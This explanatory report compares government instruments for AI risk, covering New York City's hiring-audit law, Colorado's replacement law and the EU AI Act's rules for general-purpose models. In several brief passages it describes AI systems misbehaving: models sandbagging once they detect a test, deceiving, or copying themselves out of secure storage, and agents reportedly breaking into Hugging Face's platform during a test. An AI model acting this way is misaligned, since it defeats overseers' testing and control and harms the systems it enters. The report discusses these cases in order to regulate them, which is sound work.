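# Which government policies address catastrophic AI risk and which address everyday harms

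## Two kinds of AI risk and the instruments governments use

To change what developers or users of artificial intelligence (AI) do, governments use the policy instruments they also apply to medicines, banks and power stations: duties to publish information, technical standards, licences, conditions on public contracts, grants and liability for damage. Some instruments address everyday harms that people already suffer, such as unfair rejection by a hiring program. Others address events that have not yet happened and could kill very large numbers of people. The phrase "AI regulation" covers both, and it covers voluntary guidance as well as binding law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which classifies the AI rules of five jurisdictions, warns that this loose wording can give the public a false sense of safety.

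### Deployment harm and catastrophic risk

Deployment harm is harm to identifiable people from the everyday use of an AI system. It includes discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and bad advice from a chatbot. Suppose a company uses a program to rank job applications, and the program marks down applicants over fifty. The harm recurs whenever the company advertises a post, but each rejection hurts one person by a limited amount. An auditor can find the pattern afterwards by comparing selection rates by age. The company can then switch the program off, and a court can award compensation. The harm comes from how the ranking method is used, since the same method applied to warehouse stock would discriminate against nobody.

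Suppose a general-purpose model can guide someone with no laboratory training through producing a dangerous virus. Almost every user asks it for help with e-mails and homework, but a single exception could be enough to start an epidemic, and the harm could not be undone. The danger comes from what the model can do, regardless of what its developer sells it for. It begins once training has produced the ability, because a thief or an employee could exploit the model before any customer uses it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

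Catastrophic risk is the risk that one AI-related event causes mass casualties, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's control and nobody can readily correct or stop it.

Many deployment harms are on record. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects press reports of AI incidents and hazards, counted about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reproduces these counts but cautions that press coverage and collection methods affect them, so growth in the records does not measure growth in incidents. Evidence about catastrophic risk comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert opinion.

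Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which they saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 12% with practical and affordable countermeasures. These figures summarise beliefs and are not based on observed frequencies. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. *The AI Risk Spectrum*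 (2025) also sets a high threshold, at roughly a tenth of the world's population, and places hiring bias at the other end of its scale, among individual and local risks.

The difference in evidence affects when a government needs to act. A regulator can wait for complaints about a hiring program and then correct it, because the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. With the virus, the first clear evidence might be the epidemic. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The World Internet Conference recommends fast reporting, containment and remedies for victims where harm is frequent and local. For harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and retaining the ability to shut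 the system down.

Some harms fall between the two kinds, most clearly large cyberattacks. The World Internet Conference groups them with fraud and other crime, while Saeri and colleagues group them with weapons. Both choices are defensible, since a forged e-mail may empty one bank account and an attack on a shared supplier may stop hospitals or payments across a country without killing anyone directly. Slow harms are also hard to classify. The experts in the survey estimated an 11% chance of catastrophic damage from inequality and unemployment even with countermeasures in place, but mass unemployment would build up over years and would not fit a definition based on a single event.

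### What each instrument makes someone do

The people who bear AI risks are mostly not the people who can reduce them. Saeri and colleagues found that experts rated users and the affected public as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose models, governments and standards bodies as most responsible. A developer that slows down to make a model safer bears the cost of the delay, while everyone benefits. Policy instruments change these incentives in different ways. Political scientists commonly sort them by the resource a government uses, and *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) lists four: information, legal authority, money and organisation.

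A disclosure rule requires a company to publish information about its systems or send it to a regulator, but not necessarily to change those systems. A standard describes an agreed way to build, test or document a system, and companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract requires it. Licensing is much stricter because it makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies this approach to training, so that only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky models.

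Through procurement, governments set conditions that suppliers must meet or lose the contract. A company that sells nothing to the state can ignore them. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats procurement standards as a market mechanism, alongside insurance and auditing. Public funding pays for work that companies have little reason to do on their own, such as independent testing, and its conditions bind only those who take the money. Liability requires whoever is legally responsible for a harm to pay for it afterwards, though the fear of a lawsuit or the terms of an insurance policy can also influence conduct beforehand.

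### Frontier models and compute thresholds

An instrument aimed at catastrophic risk has to single out a few AI systems from a very large number. It usually targets frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that US officials have used the legal term "dual-use foundation models" and EU legislators "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and that the terms are not synonyms.

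Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models certain legal duties apply to. The amount above which those duties begin is called a compute threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the difference between the two thresholds, in about 20 months.

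Compute has practical advantages as a regulatory threshold. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that a rule covering only training runs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars automatically excludes small developers. Regulators can also track the physical resources that large training runs use (Caputo 2025). Developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas test results require a model to test and the number of users is unknown until after release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat this timing as important for any duty that must apply early.

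The weaknesses of training-compute thresholds became plain in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming although it almost certainly fell below the usual thresholds. Such models improve when they get more computing power during use, which a count of training operations leaves out. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to reach frontier capability below the thresholds, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. Verification is also weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that governments relied on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them.

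Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute works best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They describe other possible triggers, including a model's performance on tests of dangerous skills and its number of users. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules to companies instead of models, for example to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending is easier to define than training compute and changes less often, but a spending test could miss a capable developer with a small budget. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build influential models.

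### Internal use

Many rules begin to apply when a product reaches the market, but a developer can run a powerful model for months before then, or never release it. This internal use includes testing and research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the internal version of a model can differ from the one customers get. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. The model may have permission to change the company's code, start new training runs or direct other AI systems. It may also change continuously, with no dated release that would prompt a new assessment.

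Outsiders see almost nothing of internal AI models, which do not attract the complaints, independent research and press attention that public models get whether or not their developers cooperate. Kwon and Casper identify a resulting circular problem for regulators, who may need to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to show that the law covers it, but may have no power to demand this information until they have shown that it does. Regulators in other industries avoid this problem. US nuclear inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before testing begins.

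### Five questions for any instrument

The name of an instrument reveals little about its reach, since a licence can be a formality and a disclosure rule can carry heavy fines. Five questions give a better basis for comparison:

1. What does the instrument regulate: a use, a model, a developer, or an input such as computer chips?
2. At which stage does it act: training, internal use, release, everyday use, or after harm has occurred?
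3. What level of harm triggers it?
4. Does it require a report or a result?
5. Who can check compliance, and who can order a stop?

Which risks a rule can address depends largely on whether it regulates uses of AI, models or developers. A rule on uses suits a biased hiring program, because the employer chooses the program and can stop using it. Such a rule is poorly suited to deception by an advanced model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this trait would arise in training, and that the model's users could seldom detect it or do much about it. Rules on models miss some failings by developers, such as guarding research secrets badly or not screening staff for saboteurs. A rule on developers can address those failings, but not a small employer's use of a bad hiring program.

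The stage at which a rule applies and the level of harm it covers determine when anyone has to act. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered harms involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, so a costly cyberattack that killed no one could have qualified. Anti-discrimination rules usually have no such minimum. Submitting the required document satisfies a duty to report, but a duty of result requires the system itself to behave as the law demands. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) advises legislators to name the statute, budget line or contract clause that will enforce each provision, and the people who can invoke it.

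A hypothetical rule could require any business that lets a chatbot talk to the public to make the chatbot identify itself as a machine. (Utah has a real law of this type.) The rule regulates a use of AI and applies during everyday use. Any conversation triggers it, whether or not there is harm. It requires a modest result, and anyone can check compliance by opening a chat window. It could also let the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a service that breaks it. The rule is well designed to protect against one deployment harm, deception about who is speaking. But it would not stop a chatbot that identifies itself as a machine from explaining how to make a dangerous virus, and it does not apply while only the developer's staff use the model.

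### Targeting a risk and reducing it

An instrument targets a risk when its text names the risk or singles out those who could cause it. It reduces the risk only if it changes someone's behavior in a way that makes the harm less likely or less severe. For example, a law might require developers to assess whether their models could help make biological weapons and to publish the results. A developer that found a high risk could report it accurately, release the model anyway, and still comply fully with the law.

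*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), finds no existing statute that requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not guarantee accountability or redress, but they are more hopeful about its indirect effects. They argue that if companies must publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, careless firms will attract scrutiny and careful ones will gain an advantage. That argument depends on outsiders having access to the evidence and some way to act on it.

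A measure can also reduce catastrophic risk without targeting it. The *International AI Safety Report* lists stronger critical infrastructure as one defence against AI-related shocks. A water company that can keep pumping by hand during a cyberattack limits the damage whether or not the attacker used AI.

Officials can judge a hiring law by comparing rejection rates before and after it takes effect. This method does not work for a law against a disaster that has never happened, because the disaster probably would not have happened without the law either. Officials have to look instead at whether developers postponed a release, fixed a weakness that an examiner found, or shut down a system when an authority told them to.

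## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. It addresses one everyday harm, discrimination in hiring and promotion, through audits and disclosure. The City Council passed it in late 2021. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection postponed it twice while writing the detailed rules.

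### Whom the law covers and what it requires

The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool". This means software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the job must be based at least part of the time at an office in the city, or be a remote job attached to one. The law covers software used in early screening of applications or in the final choice, but not software that looks for people who have not applied. It places no duties on the companies that make the tools, although most employers rent their tools from such companies.

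An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) does not require the employer to offer one.

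The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Local Law 144 regulates a use of AI by requiring a report about it, but it doesn't require a particular result, so an employer can publish a bad audit and keep using the tool without breaking the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them.

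### The impact ratio

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 40 of the men and 24 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. Equal selection rates would give a ratio of 1.

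Some tools give scores and leave the selection to a recruiter. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of all applicants. If 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women do so, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. In the first example, the software would have to pass 32 women to reach it. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that its criteria are relevant to the job, and an employer with a higher ratio can still be sued.

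Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal disadvantages that are not visible in the simpler figures. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 40 white men, 36 white women, 36 Black men and 28 Black women. Women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole each have a ratio of 0.84, but Black women have a ratio of 0.7 compared with white men.

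The required calculations do not include age or disability, so an audit could miss a program that marks down everyone over fifty. The first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, concerned this kind of age discrimination. The impact ratio also does not measure whether a tool works, so an app that scored everyone inaccurately could still have a perfect ratio. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for English although she had answered only in German.

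### What the students found

The main field study of the law is *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers for an audit report and a notice to applicants. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students found and asked the employers for corrections.

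The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. These figures may not represent the whole city because the sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send by e-mail.

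None of the published reports explained its figures well enough to help applicants decide whether to apply. Employers also left out 20% of the impact ratios, because the city's rules let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous applicants.

### Exempt or breaking the law?

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so a low count of audits may not mean that many are ignoring it. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially" assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

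The law can apply to one company and exempt another that rents the same program. If the first company gives the program's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and two interviews 30% each, the law applies. If the second gives the score 30%, one interview 40% and a written test 30%, it is exempt. Any bias in the program could keep an applicant from getting the job at either company. Nobody outside the companies can see the weights.

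Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". An employer without a posted audit may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. The researchers could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over coverage as "unfettered".

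There is good reason to suspect that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not determine why.

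The penalties are low enough that hiding a poor audit result can be a reasonable risk. The researchers calculate that a year of unlawful use, at $1,500 a day, costs at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs far more.

### Enforcement by complaint

The department has relied on complaints to enforce the law, which works poorly because applicants who never learn that software rejected them won't complain about it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law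 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as auditor independence and data quality. Because all 32 companies had already published audits, the review could reveal defects in those audits but not employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

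The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point means little because a missing audit could indicate either a violation or an exemption. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the law permits such searches, but Wright and colleagues had concluded that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The enforcement clause lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and does not mention inspections.

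New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and expects more aggressive enforcement. Extra staff would help enforce Local Law 144 most by looking for employers that have posted nothing.

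### Colorado repeals its broader law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more ambitious than New York's law and closer to the EU's rules for high-risk uses. It covered decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and other important matters, and it required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including risk management and impact assessments. Businesses objected to the burden, and legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026.

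Colorado's original AI law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which had passed both chambers by large majorities. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal singled out the original law's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already repealed.

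Colorado's replacement law relies on notice and individual rights, according to the General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when they are dealing with a covered system. After an unfavorable decision, a company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

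The new Colorado law gives a rejected applicant much more information about her own case than New York's law does, but it does much less to reveal differences in how software treats groups. A woman who receives an explanation and a human review still cannot tell whether the software passes women at 0.6 times the rate of men, because the listed duties do not include comparing groups.

The new law may also repeat New York's difficulty with coverage, since it applies only where software "materially influences" a decision. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 include a presumption about when software does this, which could leave companies less room to exempt themselves. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants the presumption narrowed and at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing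 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general kept the January date but promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Why the method suits hiring

Wright and colleagues defend Local Law 144 despite their findings. They argue that it makes employers measure what their software does and consider whether they need it. One company told them that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. This does not show that discrimination fell, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software, and the law requires no figures about human recruiters.

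A better argument for such laws is that hiring is well suited to measurement, because the victims are known and the software makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. The failures in New York came mostly from problems with coverage and enforcement, which legislators could fix. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the results. They would also require a common public archive of audits and consider setting a minimum impact ratio.

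The calculation needs many decisions because one selection can change the ratio sharply when there are few. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, selecting one more woman raises the ratio only from 0.6 to 0.625. If ten men and ten women apply and the software selects four men and two women, the ratio is 0.5. Selecting one more woman raises it to 0.75. For this reason, the city's rules require data from the tool's actual use and allow employers to pool their records. Auditors may use artificial test data only when there are too few real decisions.

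### Events with no past frequency

There are no records of AI-enabled epidemics to pool, and even a long period without one would reveal little about the risk. If the chance of an epidemic were 26% every year, the probability of getting through ten years without one would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, ten years without an epidemic would therefore rule out only annual risks above roughly 26%, which is far more than any government would accept. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but developers replace their models several times a year.

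Tests can supply some of the missing data. An examiner can ask a model for help with a biological weapon 10,000 times and count the refusals. Even a refusal rate of 99.99% would leave one answer that might reach the wrong person. This test measures how often the model helps, but the chance of an epidemic also depends on who asks, what materials they can get and whether they can carry out the instructions. An auditor of hiring software can compare test results with the next year's real selections, but nobody can safely make the equivalent comparison for a weapon.

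Other parts of Local Law 144 would transfer more easily to frontier models, including the independent auditor, the published summary and the ban on using a system before its audit. A training-compute threshold would also give developers less room to declare themselves exempt than New York's test of "substantial" assistance gives employers. But instead of reporting an impact ratio, the auditor would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for a danger that has never occurred, and the developer could dispute that judgment much more easily than a ratio of two percentages.

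## The EU AI Act's rules for uses and its rules for models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, combines two policy instruments. Like New York's hiring law, its rules for uses depend on an AI system's purpose, but they cover many more purposes. Its rules for models apply to companies that develop general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them, and are strictest for the most capable models. A program that scores job interviews and the language model inside it can therefore fall under different chapters of the Act, with different duties, starting dates and enforcers.

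### Prohibited practices

Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that cause serious harm by manipulating people, exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, or score people's social behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It also bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Article 99 sets fines for violations at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

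The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, added two more bans to the Act, effective December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply to systems made for the purpose and to systems that foreseeably produce such material because their developers did not install reasonable safeguards. Developers may still train models that can produce realistic images of bodies, an ability that also has medical uses.

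### High-risk uses

The Act's longest set of rules concerns high-risk uses. Some of these are in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Annex III lists the others, including uses in biometrics, education, employment, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants will have to manage the program's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Act puts most of its duties for such programs on the seller, whereas New York's law puts all of its duties on the employer. The seller must also look for bias that could lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, including age discrimination at work, which New York's audits omit. But the Act doesn't set a standard measure of bias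 like the impact ratio, so employers may find it hard to compare programs.

Some users of high-risk systems also have duties. Public bodies, for example, will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

As in New York, a company can decide for itself that the rules do not apply. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the seller makes that judgment. Unlike an employer in New York, the seller must record its reasons and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can demand to see the assessment.

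The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The digital omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Union's main reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that begins selling a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers for years. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2, 2030 to make them comply.

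The uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, do not include asking a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus. The main rule for ordinary chatbots, in force since August 2, 2026, requires only that users be told they are talking to a machine.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The rules for models have applied since August 2, 2025. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, which are the closest the Act comes to a policy against catastrophic risk.

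Article 3(65) of the Act, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

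The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in one way, because it requires no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It is narrower in another, because it covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, a risk can fall outside the definition even if it is as serious as before. Suppose that the best models of 2026 can help a novice make a deadly virus, and that the best models of 2028 can do far more. A small company's 2028 model with the abilities of 2026 might no longer qualify, even though it could still help a novice make the virus.

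activeMind.legal's *Article 51* reproduces the Act's rules for placing a model in this category. A model qualifies if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and could use this power for the small company's model. In practice, the main route is the Act's presumption for models above its compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

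The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies currently develop. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these companies assumed between five and fifteen companies. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add capability tests, or let developers show quickly that a model is not at the frontier.

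### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from the models' development, release or use. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect both the models and the computers that hold them. RGPD's *Article 55* shows that the law sets out these duties in a few lines, without specifying which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much.

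The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details the Act's rules for models. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which signed all three chapters. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. *Article 55* still applies to companies that don't sign, and requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

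Sources disagree about what a company gains by signing the Code of Practice. CSET wrote that regulators would presume that signatories comply with the Act. The digital omnibus now states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no such presumption. Companies can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that a company following it broke the law.

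Signatories must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including help that makes them possible for less skilled people
- loss of control, including through a model's deception or its copying of itself
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

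They must also consider a longer list of possible risks, such as those to privacy, the environment and equal treatment, and decide which are systemic. A model's bias can therefore be covered by the rules for models too, if its effects are large enough.

### From assessment to release

A developer that signs the safety and security chapter writes a safety framework, a document saying how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Before it puts a model on the market, it has to complete four steps:

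1. It identifies the risks and describes scenarios in which they could lead to harm.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its framework, leaving a safety margin.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards or restricts the release, and then repeats the assessment.

For the virus, the developer might start with a scenario in which someone without laboratory training tries to follow the model's instructions. Counting refusals alone would not show whether that person could get around them. The chapter therefore requires testers to work at least as hard as a realistic attacker to bring out the model's abilities. Testers should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and they must guard against a model that performs badly on purpose because it has detected the test. The chapter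 lists at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. A developer that searched early and found no qualified evaluators can also go ahead without them, but it must allow for the added uncertainty. The developer chooses the evaluators, as employers in New York choose their auditors.

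The developer sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would change. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can read what the model wrote. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

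The Code therefore goes further than a pure disclosure law. A developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable, so releasing a model that failed the developer's own criteria would break its commitment.

The security rules are less demanding than the danger might suggest. Developers must protect their models against insiders and against a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. They must also plan for other attackers they expect, so each developer must judge whether to prepare for a foreign intelligence service. A model less capable than one already available for download is exempt from these rules, because stealing it would give a thief little new.

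### Incident deadlines

Signatories must send the AI Office a first report soon after they learn that their model was involved in a serious incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model led | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or its escape from secure storage | 5 days |
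| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The two shortest deadlines are for events that could spread, such as a power failure or a stolen model. The 15-day category can cover harm to one person from a deployed model.

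Near misses have no separate reporting deadline. If a model tries to copy itself out of a company's computers and a security system stops it, the attempt may not count as a serious incident because the harm did not occur. The developer may have to revise its framework or Model Report in response, and it must mention patterns of near misses when it reports a related incident. But the Office could learn of the attempt much later than it would learn of a successful escape. Governments have few past cases of loss of control to study, so they would be waiting for some of the most useful evidence.

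### Models in internal use

Many of the Act's duties depend on whether a model is on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also puts a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act therefore arguably covers such a model when a developer's staff use it in the EU.

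It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model that staff use only in California, or to one still in testing. The Act exempts models that developers make and use solely for scientific research and development, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The law's limits became a practical dispute after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform during a test in summer 2026.

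Signatories to the Code agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. They run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more people get access to the model. But the full assessment and the Model Report are due only when the model goes on the market, so a model used only internally may have neither.

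This timing matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In the Model Report, the developer must describe how it uses the model to build, test or oversee other models, and outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of AI. This information is useful to a regulator, but for a new model it could arrive after much of the research has taken place.

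### The Commission's powers

The Commission could not enforce the duties on models for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

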